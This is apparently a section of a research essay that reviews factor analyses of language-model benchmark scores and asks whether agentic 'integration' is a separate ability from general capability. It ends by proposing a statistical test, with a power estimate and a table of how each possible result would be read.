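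One factor usually explains most of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a study of 156 models, a single factor explained 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks. But the number of factors depends on the data and method. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

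*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports a possible agentic dimension in model performance. In its principal component analysis of benchmark scores, the first component explained about half of the variance. The second, which was barely distinguishable from noise, gave high weights to agentic tasks such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude.

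This component may reflect Anthropic's training priorities more than a natural division between abilities. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability improves everything, with a "contingent" world, where developers work on many unrelated abilities at once. Scores would rise together in either world, so correlations among released models can't show that integration is inseparable from general capability, because developers may have trained both.

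Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether four benchmarks of professional work and multi-step tool use form a separate factor. Across 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, parallel analysis kept only one factor. But when Zhu predicted each of the four from the other eleven benchmarks, using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The other eight benchmarks showed a similar advantage, so the extra information was not specific to agentic work. The advantage reversed when the prediction method used decision trees.

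Abilities may look more closely linked than they are when models with different release dates are compared, because newer models are better at almost everything. Release date alone accounted for half of the variation in Zhu's first factor. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warned that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. METR's time horizons have such a range, covering models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5.

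This may help explain why studies disagree about how well other benchmarks predict agent performance. According to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), simple benchmarks predict it well. *PACE* (2026) gives a reason to expect this: both kinds of test draw on overlapping skills. But *APTBench* (2025) found that general scores predicted agent performance poorly among models whose scores had become similar. A few of those models did well on every agent benchmark, which could indicate a shared "agentic ability".

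Current evidence suggests that performance on long agentic tasks mostly tracks general capability, with weak evidence of a smaller factor specific to these tasks. That factor may not be integration, because none of these analyses compares the same stages done alone and in sequence. But general capability can't explain why a trained context manager helped agents whose own abilities hadn't changed.

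### A test of separability

The best evidence that integration is a separate ability would be a set of systems that are equally skilled at the individual stages but differ on integration, and rank in the same order across different kinds of project. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 come close to having equal stage skill, since they did equally well on ARE-bench's narrow checks but differed on requirements inherited from the project. It is unknown whether they would rank in the same order on other kinds of project.

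Researchers could test eight systems in the same harness on three kinds of project, such as image classification, language modelling and prediction from tables. They would first score each stage alone, including a judgement stage in which the system sees some results and decides what to do next. They would then run whole projects, calculate each system's residual for each kind of project, and check whether the same systems had the best residuals each time.

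Such a study would have to be large. If a system completes 40% of 50 projects, the standard error of the logarithm of its success rate is √(0.6 / (0.4 × 50)), or 0.17. Suppose the systems' true residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2. Then only 57% of the variance in the measured residuals would come from true differences between systems, even with perfect stage scores. If every system's true residual were the same on two kinds of project, the measured residuals would have an expected correlation of 0.57. With eight systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be distinguishable from chance. Running 150 projects of each kind would raise the expected correlation to 0.8, but would require 3,600 projects in total.

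| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Differences disappear once judgement counts as a stage | Research judgement |
| The ranking changes when the systems repeat the same kind of project | Inconsistency between runs, or too few projects |
| The ranking is stable but follows general benchmark scores | General capability |
| The ranking is stable only within one kind of project | Familiarity with that kind of work |
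| The ranking is stable across kinds after adjusting for stage, judgement and general scores | Separate integration ability |

Even the result in the last row could come from another lasting trait, such as persistence, unless the leading systems' advantage shrinks when every system gets a correct statement of the research state at each boundary between stages.
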